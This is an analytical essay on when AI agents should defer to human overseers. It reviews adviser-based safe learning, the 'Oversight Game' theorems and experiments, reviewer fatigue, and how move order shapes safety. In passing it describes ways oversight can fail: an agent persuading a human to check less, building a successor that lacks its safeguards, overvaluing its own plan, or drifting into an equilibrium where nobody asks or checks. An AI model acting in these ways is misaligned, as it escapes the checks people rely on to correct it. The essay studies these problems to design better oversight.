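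### A robot that expects the worst from anything new

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use pessimism instead of a measure of similarity. The robot's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of −B is possible, where B is very large. After a long run of good rewards, the robot therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

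The robot normally takes the action with the highest expected value. If its expected future value, scaled to be comparable with a single reward, falls to −1 or below, an adviser takes over until the robot's confidence recovers. Suppose B is 1,000 and the robot thinks the worst case is a reward of −1,000 in every later round. It hands over control once it gives this outcome a probability of about 0.2%. Even if it would otherwise get a perfect reward of 1 in every round, its expected value would be 0.998 − 0.002 × 1,000, or about −1.

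The robot also hands over control at random for stretches of time, which become longer but less frequent. By watching what happens, it learns strategies it would have avoided as too risky. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as the best of its advisers, except in a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

Their safety result is that, for any simple event that has never happened before, a large enough B keeps the robot from causing it until one of its advisers has. The robot's beliefs cover every environment that a computer program could describe, with more weight on simpler programs. It can't rule out those in which the event leads to the worst reward forever, so it avoids causing the event.

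To be large enough, B has to double with every additional bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event. If that program takes 100 bits, B has to be at least of the order of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The bound on how often the robot hands over control for safety grows in proportion to B, so a B that large makes the bound useless. The result seems to protect against disasters with a very short description, and most real disasters probably don't have one.

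Ebtekar and Cohen mention other limits. No computer can run the exact algorithm, although an approximation might be possible. The robot doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids harmless actions that no adviser has tried. It could also build a successor that lacks its pessimism, and an adviser who then took control of the original robot might be unable to stop the successor.

### What the guarantees demand

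The five results promise different things in return for different assumptions:

| Result | The adviser must | The robot must start with | The robot approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Almost never enter a trap, and favour the best action | Hypotheses that include the truth | The best policy |
| Kosoy (2019) | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | The best policy |
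| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Follow a fixed policy from a known set | That set, and a measure of similarity | The adviser's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Follow a fixed policy from a known set | That set, and a measure of similarity | The adviser's total reward |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the disaster | Beliefs that include the true environment | The best adviser |

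Kosoy's robots can become much better than their advisers, because they use the advice to find out what is safe or best and then act more consistently. But the truth has to be among their hypotheses. If every hypothesis on the 2019 robot's list wrongly implies that the adviser might take action *b*, the robot counts *b* as safe and may end up in the trap without asking. The robot might also see something that is impossible under all its remaining hypotheses. Kosoy's proof doesn't restrict what the robot does then, since this can happen only if it has discarded the truth or never had it. Deferring would be sensible, but the designer would have to add it.

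Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid listing possible worlds, partly because updating probabilities over many complicated worlds takes too much computation. But their robot still has to know a set of policies that contains the adviser's. If the adviser's policy isn't in that set, the similarity check still limits the harm from each mistake, but nothing limits how many mistakes the robot makes. If each mistake had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 100,000 mistakes would make one almost certain.

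All these robots depend on safe advice. If the adviser makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 rounds on average, the adviser's chance of lasting a million rounds is about 0.005%, so a robot that only matches the adviser has achieved nothing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that if no one can do a job safely enough to be the adviser, it may be better not to give the job to a machine. Their adviser at least needs to know only one safe thing to do, while a human with an off switch has to recognize every dangerous proposal.

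Even that can be too much if the robot sees more than the adviser does. In these models, the adviser's choice can depend on everything the robot sees. But the operator in Tong's warehouse can't see that the shelf is damaged, and would show the robot how to go ahead. A robot that treated this as proof of safety would wrongly learn that going ahead is safe. The robot may also bring the adviser into situations they would never have got into themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem, since each adviser who takes over inherits the results of what the others did.

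The assumption that similar cases call for similar actions depends on how the cases are described. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would make two very different cases look similar. They answer that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The robot doesn't need that description, only a way to find out how far the current case is from those it has asked about.

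In practice, telling whether a case is familiar may be as hard as the original problem. A robot that compares boxes of papers by size, weight and label will treat a box containing a manuscript as familiar if it looks like the last twenty boxes of receipts. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues admit that their algorithm needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has. We can't simply drop the assumption either. If any departure from the adviser's choice could be fatal, however familiar the case looked, the robot would have to make no mistakes at all. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that no algorithm can guarantee this while rarely asking.

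*YRC-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for learning when to hand control to an expert, makes the problem harder in a realistic way. The machine must learn its rule for asking during training, without access to the expert, and then use it on tasks that differ from those it trained on, whereas the robots in the theorems can ask from the first round.

### If there is nobody to ask

People may not be able to supervise every AI system as the number of systems grows. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a robot that has no adviser but can always do nothing, for a reward of 0. The robot also has a policy that works well in familiar situations. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be any size. Similar situations give similar rewards. Doing nothing is safe, but the robot doesn't learn what reward the policy would have given.

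Liaw and Plaut prove that a robot can't safely ignore how unfamiliar a situation is, even once. Suppose the loss from following the policy grows in proportion to the distance from familiar situations, and very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Then a robot that always follows its policy in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Many standard learning methods do this because they begin by trying every option.

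Their robot follows its policy only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops wherever the evidence shows that the policy does harm. If the situations keep coming from the same source, its average loss per round goes to zero. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the robot can't learn whether its policy is excellent or disastrous there without risking the disaster. An adviser could settle the question with one demonstration. Without an adviser, the robot has to refrain from acting every time.

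## How can a robot and its overseer learn together when to check?

The learning robots described so far had an adviser who always answered and whose policy never changed. But a person supervising a busy AI agent can study a request or approve it without looking, and may still be learning which requests deserve attention while the robot learns which ones to make. *The Oversight Game*, which Will Overman and Mohsen Bayati released in October 2025 and have since revised, models the robot's choice of when to ask together with the person's choice of when to check.

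The game starts with an AI system that nobody will retrain. Its fixed policy, the base policy, proposes an action in each state, and the robot decides only whether to act on the proposal or ask about it. At the same moment, the human decides whether to trust the robot or check. (Overman and Bayati call the four choices play, ask, trust and oversee.)

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
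| Robot acts | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| Robot asks | The proposal goes ahead | The human can correct it |

A correction happens only if the robot asks and the human checks. The correction is either a safer action or a shutdown, depending on the version of the game. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot and human choose again, with discount factor γ.

The off-switch game is the special case of the Oversight Game with one decision and a human who always checks. There, the robot asks because it is unsure what the human wants. The robot in the Oversight Game doesn't have to be unsure, because the reward set by the designers gives it a reason to ask.

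### Potential games

The main theorem applies to potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. In a potential game, whenever one player changes their policy and the others keep theirs, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a function called the potential, which is the same for all players.

The players' payoffs don't have to be equal. Suppose a robot and a human get the same payoff from what happens to a box of papers, but the human also loses 1 whenever the robot interrupts them. In a single decision, the human can't avoid this loss by choosing to trust or to check, so it never affects their choice. The shared payoff, which excludes the interruption loss, can therefore serve as the potential.

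Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the idea to games with many steps. In such a game, one can write the values that the robot and the human expect as

Vᴿ = Φ(πᴿ, πᴴ) + Dᴿ(πᴴ)

Vᴴ = Φ(πᴿ, πᴴ) + Dᴴ(πᴿ)

Here πᴿ and πᴴ are the robot's and the human's policies, and Φ is the potential. Dᴿ is a part of the robot's value that depends only on the human's policy, and Dᴴ is a part of the human's value that depends only on the robot's policy.

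This structure helps the players learn. Leonardos and colleagues prove that if each player keeps making small improvements to their own policy, judged by their own payoff, the pair approaches a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to communicate, because any change that helps one of them also raises the potential. But the equilibrium they reach need not be the best one, and the process may be slow. If the players have to estimate their payoffs from experience, the proven limit on the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁶, where ε is how far from an equilibrium they may end up, so halving ε multiplies the limit by 64.

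A game can be a potential game at every step without being one overall, because each player's actions affect which states come next. Suppose each check lowers the human's reward but not the robot's. This causes no difficulty in a single decision, but over many steps the robot's choices can lead to states where the human has to check more often, and the robot has no reason to avoid those states. The human's loss then depends on both policies, and in general no single potential captures both players' incentives.

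### The local alignment theorem

Suppose a robot that would have asked in some state *s* finds that it would do better by acting. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, this change can't make the human worse off. The game must be a potential game, and it must satisfy what they call the ask-burden assumption:

Dᴴ(act at *s*) ≥ Dᴴ(ask at *s*)

So the part of the human's value outside the potential doesn't fall when the robot stops asking. The proof compares two robot policies that differ only in state *s* and keeps the human's policy fixed.

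1. Since the human's policy doesn't change, neither does Dᴿ. The robot's gain from acting is therefore exactly the change in the potential, Φ(act) − Φ(ask).
2. By assumption, the robot doesn't lose by acting. So Φ(act) − Φ(ask) is at least 0.
3. The human's gain is [Φ(act) − Φ(ask)] + [Dᴴ(act) − Dᴴ(ask)].
4. The first bracket is at least 0 by step 2, and the second is at least 0 by the ask-burden assumption. So the human doesn't lose either.

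Without the second condition, the robot can gain by acting while the human loses. Suppose the potential is 4 if the robot acts and 3 if it asks, but being asked is worth an extra 2 to the human because it keeps them informed about the robot's work. The robot then gains 1 by acting instead of asking, but the human's value falls from 5 to 4.

Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to a robot that changes its policy one state at a time. If no switch from asking to acting lowers the robot's value from the starting state, then no switch lowers the human's value from that state either. This holds because changing the policy in one state affects the value from the start only through visits to that state, so a gain there can't become a loss at the start.

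The plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game* goes further and presents the proof as showing that an AI can't gain from greater independence while the human loses. The theorem covers only switches from asking to acting while the human's policy stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a robot that gains independence by, for example, persuading the human to check less. It also compares the human's value only with what it was before the switch. If the human never checks, asking achieves nothing, so a robot that stops asking leaves the human no worse off than before, even if its actions are dangerous.

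### Where the conditions hold

The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the robot and the human the same reward. The potential is then their common value, and Dᴿ and Dᴴ are both zero. But this makes the theorem immediate, since whatever raises the robot's value raises the human's by the same amount. Overman and Bayati agree that this case is straightforward, but defend it as a concrete design that meets the conditions exactly and allows further guarantees about safety and performance.

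They also offer a version in which the rewards differ, called strict shutdown. A check always shuts the robot down, each question costs the human *c*, and the robot pays nothing. Let *v*ᴿ be the value of the proposed action and everything after it to the robot, and *v*ᴴ its value to the human. If the human checks with probability *q*, then by acting instead of asking

- the robot gains *q* × *v*ᴿ, because it avoids a possible shutdown;
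- the human gains *q* × *v*ᴴ + *c*, because they also avoid the question.

The difference between these gains is *q*(*v*ᴴ − *v*ᴿ) + *c*. To make sure that it isn't negative, Overman and Bayati assume that the human values the proposed action at least as much as the robot does (*v*ᴴ ≥ *v*ᴿ).

That assumption rules out a robot that overvalues its own plan, which is the kind people worry about most. Suppose throwing out a box is worth 4 to the robot and −20 to the human, the human checks half the time, and each question lowers the human's payoff by 1. On average, the robot gains 2 by not asking, and the human loses 9.

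Strict shutdown also poses a technical problem because it is rarely a potential game. Suppose that in a single decision the robot starts by acting and the human by trusting, and they change one choice at a time until both are back where they began. When the robot switches to asking, its payoff stays the same, because the human still trusts it. When the human switches to checking, they lose *v*ᴴ. When the robot switches back to acting, it gains *v*ᴿ, and the human's return to trusting changes nothing. In a potential game these four changes must add up to zero, since the potential ends where it started. Here they add up to *v*ᴿ − *v*ᴴ, so strict shutdown can be a potential game only if the two values are equal.

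The conclusion still holds without a potential. If *v*ᴴ is at least *v*ᴿ and the robot doesn't lose by acting, then by the formulas above the human doesn't lose either. But then the result depends entirely on assuming that the human likes the robot's plan at least as much as the robot does.

### A shared reward for safety

In their main design, Overman and Bayati give both players a reward with three penalties:

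R = −λ × [an unsafe action happens] − *c*ₐ × [the robot asks] − *c*ₒ × [the human checks]

Each bracket is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for the task. The base policy already pursues the task, and the designers may not know what reward it learned from. They need only a list of the unsafe actions in each state and the penalties for asking and checking.

Overman and Bayati call a pair of policies safe if it never leads to an unsafe action. Among the safe pairs, they pick one with the lowest expected discounted cost of asking and checking. This pair is an equilibrium as long as the players consider only changes that keep it safe. Safe pairs never incur the λ penalty, so their reward is minus the cost of oversight, and no safe change can improve on the lowest cost.

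Real learners don't restrict themselves to safe changes. In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, a question and a check cost 0.2 together and an unsafe action costs 50. Players who simply maximize this reward would skip any check that prevents an unsafe action less than once in 250 times. To rule this out, Overman and Bayati require

λ > (*c*ₐ + *c*ₒ) / ((1 − γ)η)

where η is a minimum probability that an unsafe pair of policies ever leads to an unsafe action. If γ is 0.99 and η is 0.1, λ has to exceed 200. No such minimum exists for randomized policies, which can include an unsafe action as rarely as one likes, but one does exist for policies without randomness, because a finite game has only finitely many of them. The published proof also counts a late violation at full weight although the reward discounts it, so the true threshold can be higher.

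Another theorem limits how much oversight can hurt the task. Suppose each correction, followed by a return to the base policy, loses at most ε of the value that the base policy would have earned. Then the total loss is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, this is 10. When shutdown is the only correction, the bound is useful only if shutting down was nearly the best action.

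The design's hardest requirement to meet is the list of unsafe actions. If designers could list the unsafe actions in every state, they could block them and wouldn't need a human. However, the list is necessary only during training, and the players may learn habits that carry over to situations nobody has listed. People also may not agree on what belongs on the list. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which Turan describes as moderate. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

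### When the rewards are only roughly shared

Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that are almost the same. Each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step, in either direction. If the robot doesn't lose by switching from asking to acting in one state, the human's value can't fall by more than

4κ / (1 − γ)

The private part of each player's reward adds up to at most κ/(1 − γ) over time, so each player's value is within that distance of the shared value. A player's gain from a switch is the difference between two values, so it can differ from the change in the shared value by at most twice as much, 2κ/(1 − γ). The robot's gain and the human's gain can therefore differ from each other by at most 4κ/(1 − γ).

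The bound doesn't require a potential game or the ask-burden assumption, but it is loose. With γ at 0.99 and a private part of only 0.1 per step, the bound allows the human to lose up to 40, which is most of the penalty for an unsafe action in the first experiment.

A related result might be more useful to a designer. If the robot's and the human's values never differ by more than δ, and the robot gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking, then the human gains too. A cautious robot could therefore act without asking only when its gain from doing so exceeds 2δ. Someone would still have to estimate how far the robot's values can be from the human's to set that threshold.

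### Learning to avoid lava

The first experiment uses a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. Overman and Bayati trained a base policy to cross a 10-by-12 grid along dirt corridors to a goal. They then put lava in three places along the corridors without retraining the policy, so its usual route ran through all three.

In this game the human can recognize danger but doesn't know the best way around it. When the robot asks and the human checks, the system makes a random safe move. The penalty is 50 for entering lava, 0.1 each for asking and checking, and 0.05 for every step to discourage wandering. The players share the same reward, and each learned from it separately.

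Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players began by intervening about half the time and ended at 28.2%. By then, the robot asked near the lava and acted elsewhere. That still seems like a lot of oversight for three patches of lava, perhaps partly because a random correction can send the robot somewhere that requires another correction.

The lava was new to the base policy, but the players learned where it was by running into it during training. Outside a simulation, they would need an adviser who already knew where it was.

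In a second version, each question reduced only the robot's reward, by 0.05, and each check reduced only the human's, by 0.5. The players again avoided all violations, but the robot asked in about 40% of steps and the human checked in only about 32%. So in at least 8% of steps the robot asked and the human let the proposal through unchecked. Overman and Bayati present this as support for their result on roughly shared rewards. But with a private penalty as large as 0.5 and γ at 0.99, their bound allows the human to lose 200, four times the penalty for entering lava. The players more likely did well because they shared a penalty far larger than their private ones.

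### Two language models as robot and human

The 2025 workshop version of *The Oversight Game* included experiments only in gridworlds. The 2026 version adds a test with language models, based on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a small game with seven to ten states, at most two or three of them risky. The two players were copies of a model with about 30 billion parameters, each with its own small set of trainable weights. They trained on 114 of the games, and Overman and Bayati tested them on the other 30.

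In one scenario, a user is hosting a party from 8 p.m. and asks the assistant to give house access to everyone invited by email. The assistant may misread the guest list, and the user hasn't said when the access should end. If the assistant goes ahead without a check, reading the guest list has an 80% chance of causing harm worth −40, and setting the end time has a 75% chance. Asking and checking each carry a penalty of 3 at every step.

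If the robot never asks, the expected reward is −32. If it asks and the human checks at every step, the reward is about −18, because most of the checks are useless. If they check only the two risky steps, it is about 10.5. (The paper gives 21 for this last policy, but that figure omits half the cost of the checks and the 30% chance that the first one ends the task.)

Over ten training runs, the average reward on the 30 test games rose from about −20 to 8.4. The players intervened at these rates:

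| | Early in training | After training | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot asks, risky states | about 85% | 99.4% | 97.9–100% |
| Human checks, risky states | about 85% | 99.8% | 98–100% |
| Robot asks, safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% | 0–19.3% |
| Human checks, safe states | 40–50% | 2.7% | 0–7% |

The models asked and checked in most risky states from the start, so training mainly taught them to stop doing so in safe ones. This is useful because an assistant that asks at nearly half of all harmless steps would soon annoy its user.

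The games made the distinction fairly easy, though. In the party scenario, the description of the second risky state mentions that the user gave a starting time "but no end time". An assistant in real use would have to notice the omission itself. The players also never faced a close call. Even on the paper's lowest figures, acting alone in a risky state has an expected loss of about 9, compared with 6 for asking and checking.

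The biggest limitation is that a language model played the human. It was a copy of the robot's model and was given the same description of each state and nearly the same instructions, so it isn't surprising that the two agreed about when to check. Its checks also never failed. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work, and reply that they wanted to find out whether two separate learners could discover a coordinated policy. The experiment answers that question, at least for these games.

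They say they trained two players, though a single policy could have decided when to check, because the players' best policies differ if the penalties for asking and checking differ. They also regard the game partly as a description of when an AI can safely act independently, however it was trained. Using the game this way depends on whether a real human and a real AI are in a potential game, which the experiments don't address.

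*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of decades of research on automation, gives a reason to doubt that a model can stand in for the human. It argues that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable and that working with agents can weaken a person's ability to oversee them, and it warns that training can reinforce this decline. That could happen through the shared reward. If the human approves everything, the robot loses some reward each time it asks and gains nothing from the answer, so it learns to ask less. The human then has even less reason to stay alert, and the pair can settle into an equilibrium in which nobody asks or checks.

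### When the human has to learn that requests matter

Both players in the Oversight Game know the state and the rewards. Tong keeps the four choices but gives each player private information. In the warehouse with the damaged shelf, the robot has no reason to ask if the operator treats requests as routine. Tong also studies what happens when that situation recurs.

The operator can learn from accidents. Each time the robot goes ahead, she sees the result and revises her belief that the robot's proposals are hazardous. She begins at 30% and would start checking at about 34%. The expected number of rounds before she starts checking is roughly *L*/η, where *L* is the log-odds distance between the two beliefs and η here is the average amount of evidence in one result. In the warehouse, a single round is enough, because even an ordinary-looking pick is twice as likely with a damaged shelf as with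 a sound one and would raise her belief to 46%. But there is a 90% chance that the round ends with a dropped item or a toppled stack.

The robot can also teach her what its requests mean, by asking every time the shelf is damaged and never otherwise. Tong assumes that the operator decides whether to check before she sees the request, so she still approves the first one, but she checks from the next round on. The robot pays for a question now so that later ones will work. Compared with never asking, this is worthwhile if the probability that the operator minds the damage is above

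100 / (γ × 840)

With γ at 0.9, the threshold is about 13%, slightly higher than the 12% for a single round in which she responds at once.

Tong leaves open whether teaching is better than letting the operator learn from accidents. In the warehouse, teaching is worse because it loses an extra 100 on the first request, while either way the first dangerous action goes ahead and the operator is wary by the second round. Teaching should be more valuable when results are hard to interpret, for example when a coding agent introduces a bug that takes months to show up. It would be better still if the operator learned what a request meant before the first one arrived.

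### Spending limited attention

The summary of *The Oversight Game* gives human fatigue as a reason for the research, because a human stops giving useful answers if an AI asks too often. But in the experiments, every check carries the same penalty and works equally well, no matter how many came before it.

Turan simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer judges every action correctly up to some capacity, and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A language model gives each of the 125 coding actions a risk score, and the system sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. It runs the others automatically. The table shows how many of the dangerous actions got through:

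| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan stresses that this follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue and isn't a finding about people. The levels are also high because the examples were deliberately hard and the model scored them poorly. Still, the simulation shows that a robot shouldn't treat an extra question as harmless just because it takes a few seconds to answer. The Oversight Game could include this fatigue if its state recorded how many checks the human had done recently. Both players could then learn to save the human's attention for later.

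Even a reviewer who never tires can do only a limited number of checks. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) notes that someone who rechecks reliable software has less time for fragile software, and recommends putting effort where it improves the result most. Suppose a person can check ten actions a day. Four of the day's proposals each have a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so a reliable check on one of them prevents an expected loss of 10. Fifty others each have a 10% chance of losing 20, so a reliable check on one of those prevents an expected loss of 2. The person should check the first four and any six of the rest.

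One more question would then displace a check worth 2, so the cost of asking that day should be 2. If all the proposals were like the first four, it should be 10. A robot that works alongside others can't determine this cost from its own task. A fixed cost, like those in the Oversight Game's experiments, will be wrong whenever the human's workload changes.

Often nobody knows beforehand which tasks need the most checking. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed number of human checks among tasks when the AI's reliability on each is unknown. Every check corrects the estimate for one task and shows how much that task needs further checks. Their method favours tasks that could be difficult until the evidence shows otherwise. It matched the accuracy of an even division with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison and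 up to 4.5% fewer in another. These reductions are modest, and they come from data analysis, where a missed error is less dangerous than for an agent that deletes files.

The timing of reviews also matters when an agent's later work builds on its earlier work. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a human who can review only some stages of a long project. At each review, the human can ask for changes to everything the agent has produced so far, and the agent remembers the feedback in later stages. An early review can guide more of the project, but a late one can catch more mistakes.

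*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent that carries out long tasks. It recommends matching checks to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing them as the agent proves reliable. The more harm a mistake would do, the longer the record of reliability needs to be. If an agent has done something *n* times without a mistake, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. Suppose asking the human lowers the reward by 1. If a mistake lowers it by 20, about 60 actions without a mistake are enough to justify no longer asking. If a mistake lowers it by 1,000, it takes about 3,000. The record also has to count every mistake that the human caught, because the human will no longer be there to catch them once the checks stop.

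## Why does it matter who moves first?

The order of moves affects what each side knows when it chooses and who makes the final decision. In the Off-Switch Game, the robot proposes an action and waits for the human's answer. In the Oversight Game, the robot decides whether to ask at the same time as the human decides whether to check. In a third arrangement, the human first gives an order, which the robot then follows or ignores.

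| Arrangement | What the robot knows when it chooses | What the human knows when they choose | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot proposes first | What it has seen, but not the answer | What they have seen, and that the robot asked | The human, if the robot asks |
| Human orders first | What it has seen, and the order | What they have seen, but not the robot's reply | The robot |
| Both choose at once | What it has seen, and a guess about the human | What they have seen, and a guess about the robot | Neither, because a correction takes both |

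### One dangerous action

Take a single state of the Oversight Game in which the proposed action is unsafe and both players know it. In the lava experiment in *The Oversight Game*, an unsafe action loses 50, and asking and checking lose 0.1 each. Both players receive the same payoff (leaving out a small penalty per step, which is the same in every cell):

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
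| Robot acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Robot asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Suppose the robot and the human choose at the same time. If the robot asks and the human checks, the payoff is −0.2, and either of them would lower it to −50.1 by switching alone. If the robot acts and the human trusts, the payoff is −50. A robot that switches to asking then loses another 0.1 because the human isn't checking, and a human who switches to checking loses the same amount because the robot isn't asking. Both pairs of choices are therefore Nash equilibria, although the second loses 250 times as much as the first.

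Now suppose the robot goes first and the human sees its choice. If the robot asks, the human checks, because checking gives −0.2 and trusting gives −50.1. If the robot acts, the human trusts, because trusting gives −50 and checking gives −50.1. The robot can work this out in advance, so it asks, because asking leads to −0.2 and acting leads to −50. Game theorists call this backward induction because it starts from the last move.

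The result is the same if the human goes first. The robot will ask if it sees the human checking and act if it sees the human trusting, so the human checks. When both players recognize the danger, either order leaves only the good equilibrium, as long as the second mover sees the first move.

Backward induction also assumes that the second mover responds sensibly. If the human plans to approve whatever the robot proposes, the robot has no reason to ask, and the payoff is again −50. Because the robot never asks, the human never has to carry out the plan, so their two strategies are still a Nash equilibrium of the game with turns. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because a human who knew about the danger would not stick to the plan once asked. Real people do sometimes approve everything, and a robot that expects this should not rely on backward induction.

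### How likely a check has to be

When both choose at once, the robot has to estimate the chance that the human is checking. Call it *q*. In the dangerous state, asking is worth −50.1 + 49.9*q* and acting is worth −50 − 0.1*q*. Asking is better when 50*q* is more than 0.1, or in general when

*q* > cost of asking / penalty for the unsafe action

Here the ratio is 0.2%, so the robot should ask even if the human hardly ever checks. If the penalty were only 1 and asking and checking cost 0.4 each, asking and checking would still be the best pair of choices, with a payoff of −0.8 instead of −1. But the robot should ask only if the chance of a check is above 40%. A robot that expects the human to check one time in three should therefore ask in the first case and act in the second. The human faces the same calculation, with the chance that the robot asks in place of *q* and the cost of checking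 in place of the cost of asking.

For two players who are learning, this ratio is a tipping point. If both start above it, each has a reason to ask or check more often, which strengthens the other's reason. If both start below it, they drift towards never asking or checking. In both of the Oversight Game's experiments, the players started above it, which probably helped them succeed. A pair that rarely asked at the start might have learned to stop completely. The tipping point was 0.2% in the lava world and at most about a third for the language models (a penalty of 3 for asking, divided by an expected loss of at least 9).

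Raising the penalty for the unsafe action to a million would lower the tipping point to one in ten million, but it wouldn't remove the bad equilibrium. A robot facing a human who never checks would still gain nothing by asking.

The Oversight Game's theorem about penalties doesn't solve this, because it applies to the best joint policy, not to every equilibrium. Players who learn in a potential game are guaranteed only to approach some equilibrium, which may not be the best joint policy, so the two results together don't ensure that the players learn to be safe.

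### Who has to notice the danger

Often only one side can see that an action is unsafe, and then the order does matter. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and the penalties are still 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and checking. The best total that the pair can achieve over the 1,000 proposals is:

| | Robot goes first | Human goes first | Both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
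| Only the robot can tell | −0.2 | −50 | −50 |
| Only the human can tell | −50 | −0.2 | −50 |
| Both can tell | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If only the robot can tell which proposal is unsafe and it moves first, it asks about that one and the human checks only that one. If the human moves first, or at the same time, they don't know which proposal to check. Checking all of them would lose 100.1, so it is better to check none and lose 50 on the unsafe one.

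If only the human can tell which proposal needs checking, the human should go first. They can announce that they want to check that proposal, and the robot responds by asking. If the robot went first, it would have to ask 1,000 times to be sure of asking about the right one.

The side that can recognize the danger should therefore go first, because the other side can learn from its move when to pay attention. In Tong's warehouse, for example, the robot's request served as the warning about the damaged shelf. A coding agent that has read the whole codebase is better placed to warn about a hidden bug, while its user is better placed to warn about an email that would offend a particular client.

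Robots and humans both miss some dangers, which makes choosing at the same time less attractive even when both can see the situation. Suppose each independently notices 90% of dangers, and the robot asks and the human checks only after noticing one. A correction requires both, so it happens in only 81% of dangerous cases. If the robot goes first and the human checks whenever asked, the figure rises to 90%.

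The remaining 10% are cases in which the robot sees nothing wrong, so the human never hears about them. If either side could start a check alone, only 1% of dangers would get through. The Oversight Game doesn't allow this, because the human can't override a robot that acts.

### When there is no time to wait

Moving first helps only if the other side can respond in time. *The Oversight Game* has the human and robot choose simultaneously because people can't watch every decision as it happens, so in practice they have already chosen whether to oversee by the time the robot decides. It doesn't let the human override the robot, to represent settings where stepping in would be impractical or impossible.

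Suppose waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by *w*. In the dangerous state, going first and asking is then worth −0.2 − *w*, which is better than acting unless *w* is above 49.8. For a box of papers, *w* is close to zero. But a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so if a passenger takes three seconds to reply, the car is already more than 80 metres past the place the question was about. Stopping in a fast lane could also be worse than carrying on. The off-switch game avoids both problems because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that nothing changes while the human decides and that stopping is always worth 0.

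The passenger made their real choice earlier, when they decided whether to watch the road or read. In game theory, choices count as simultaneous if neither side sees the other's before choosing, even if they happen minutes apart. If the car had a camera showing whether the passenger was watching, the passenger's choice would become the first move, and the car could choose to hand over control only when the passenger was ready to take it.

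### A rule announced in advance

A human can also go first by announcing a standing rule that covers every later decision, such as "Ask me before you delete anything, and I will look at every request." The robot knows the rule before it makes each choice, so it can reason backwards from the human's promised response.

Game theorists call the player who moves first the leader and the other the follower, and they call the solution of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 2010 result by von Stengel and Zamir that a leader who can commit to a policy, including a randomized one, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once. When the players share a payoff, this is true because the leader can commit to their half of the best pair of policies, and the follower can't do better than to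 play the other half.

Commitment can be difficult when interests differ. In one example in the paper, one of the leader's two actions is better for it whatever the follower does. When both choose at once, the leader takes that action and earns 2. If it instead commits to taking the worse action some of the time, the follower changes its reply and the leader earns 3.5. This works only if the follower believes the leader will keep its commitment, even though the leader would earn more by breaking it.

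In the dangerous state, the robot asks about an action that would lose 50, so the human wants to check it even without having promised to. The temptation to skip checks appears when most requests are harmless. Checking a request loses 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the action is unsafe is above 0.2%. If the robot asks about everything and only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the human does better to stop reading the requests, even if they promised to read them.

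A rule can therefore fail because it covers too many safe cases. Following the rule loses 0.2 per case, for one question and one check, and an unsafe action loses 50, so the rule is worth following only if more than 0.4% of the cases it covers are unsafe. On a computer full of temporary files, the share of unsafe deletions may be too low to justify "Ask before you delete anything." Limiting the rule to files that have no backup might raise the share enough.

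The robot should also consider how often the human keeps the promise. It still has good reason to ask if the penalty is 50 and the human reads only one request in a hundred, but not if the penalty is 1, the cost is 0.4, and the human reads one in three.

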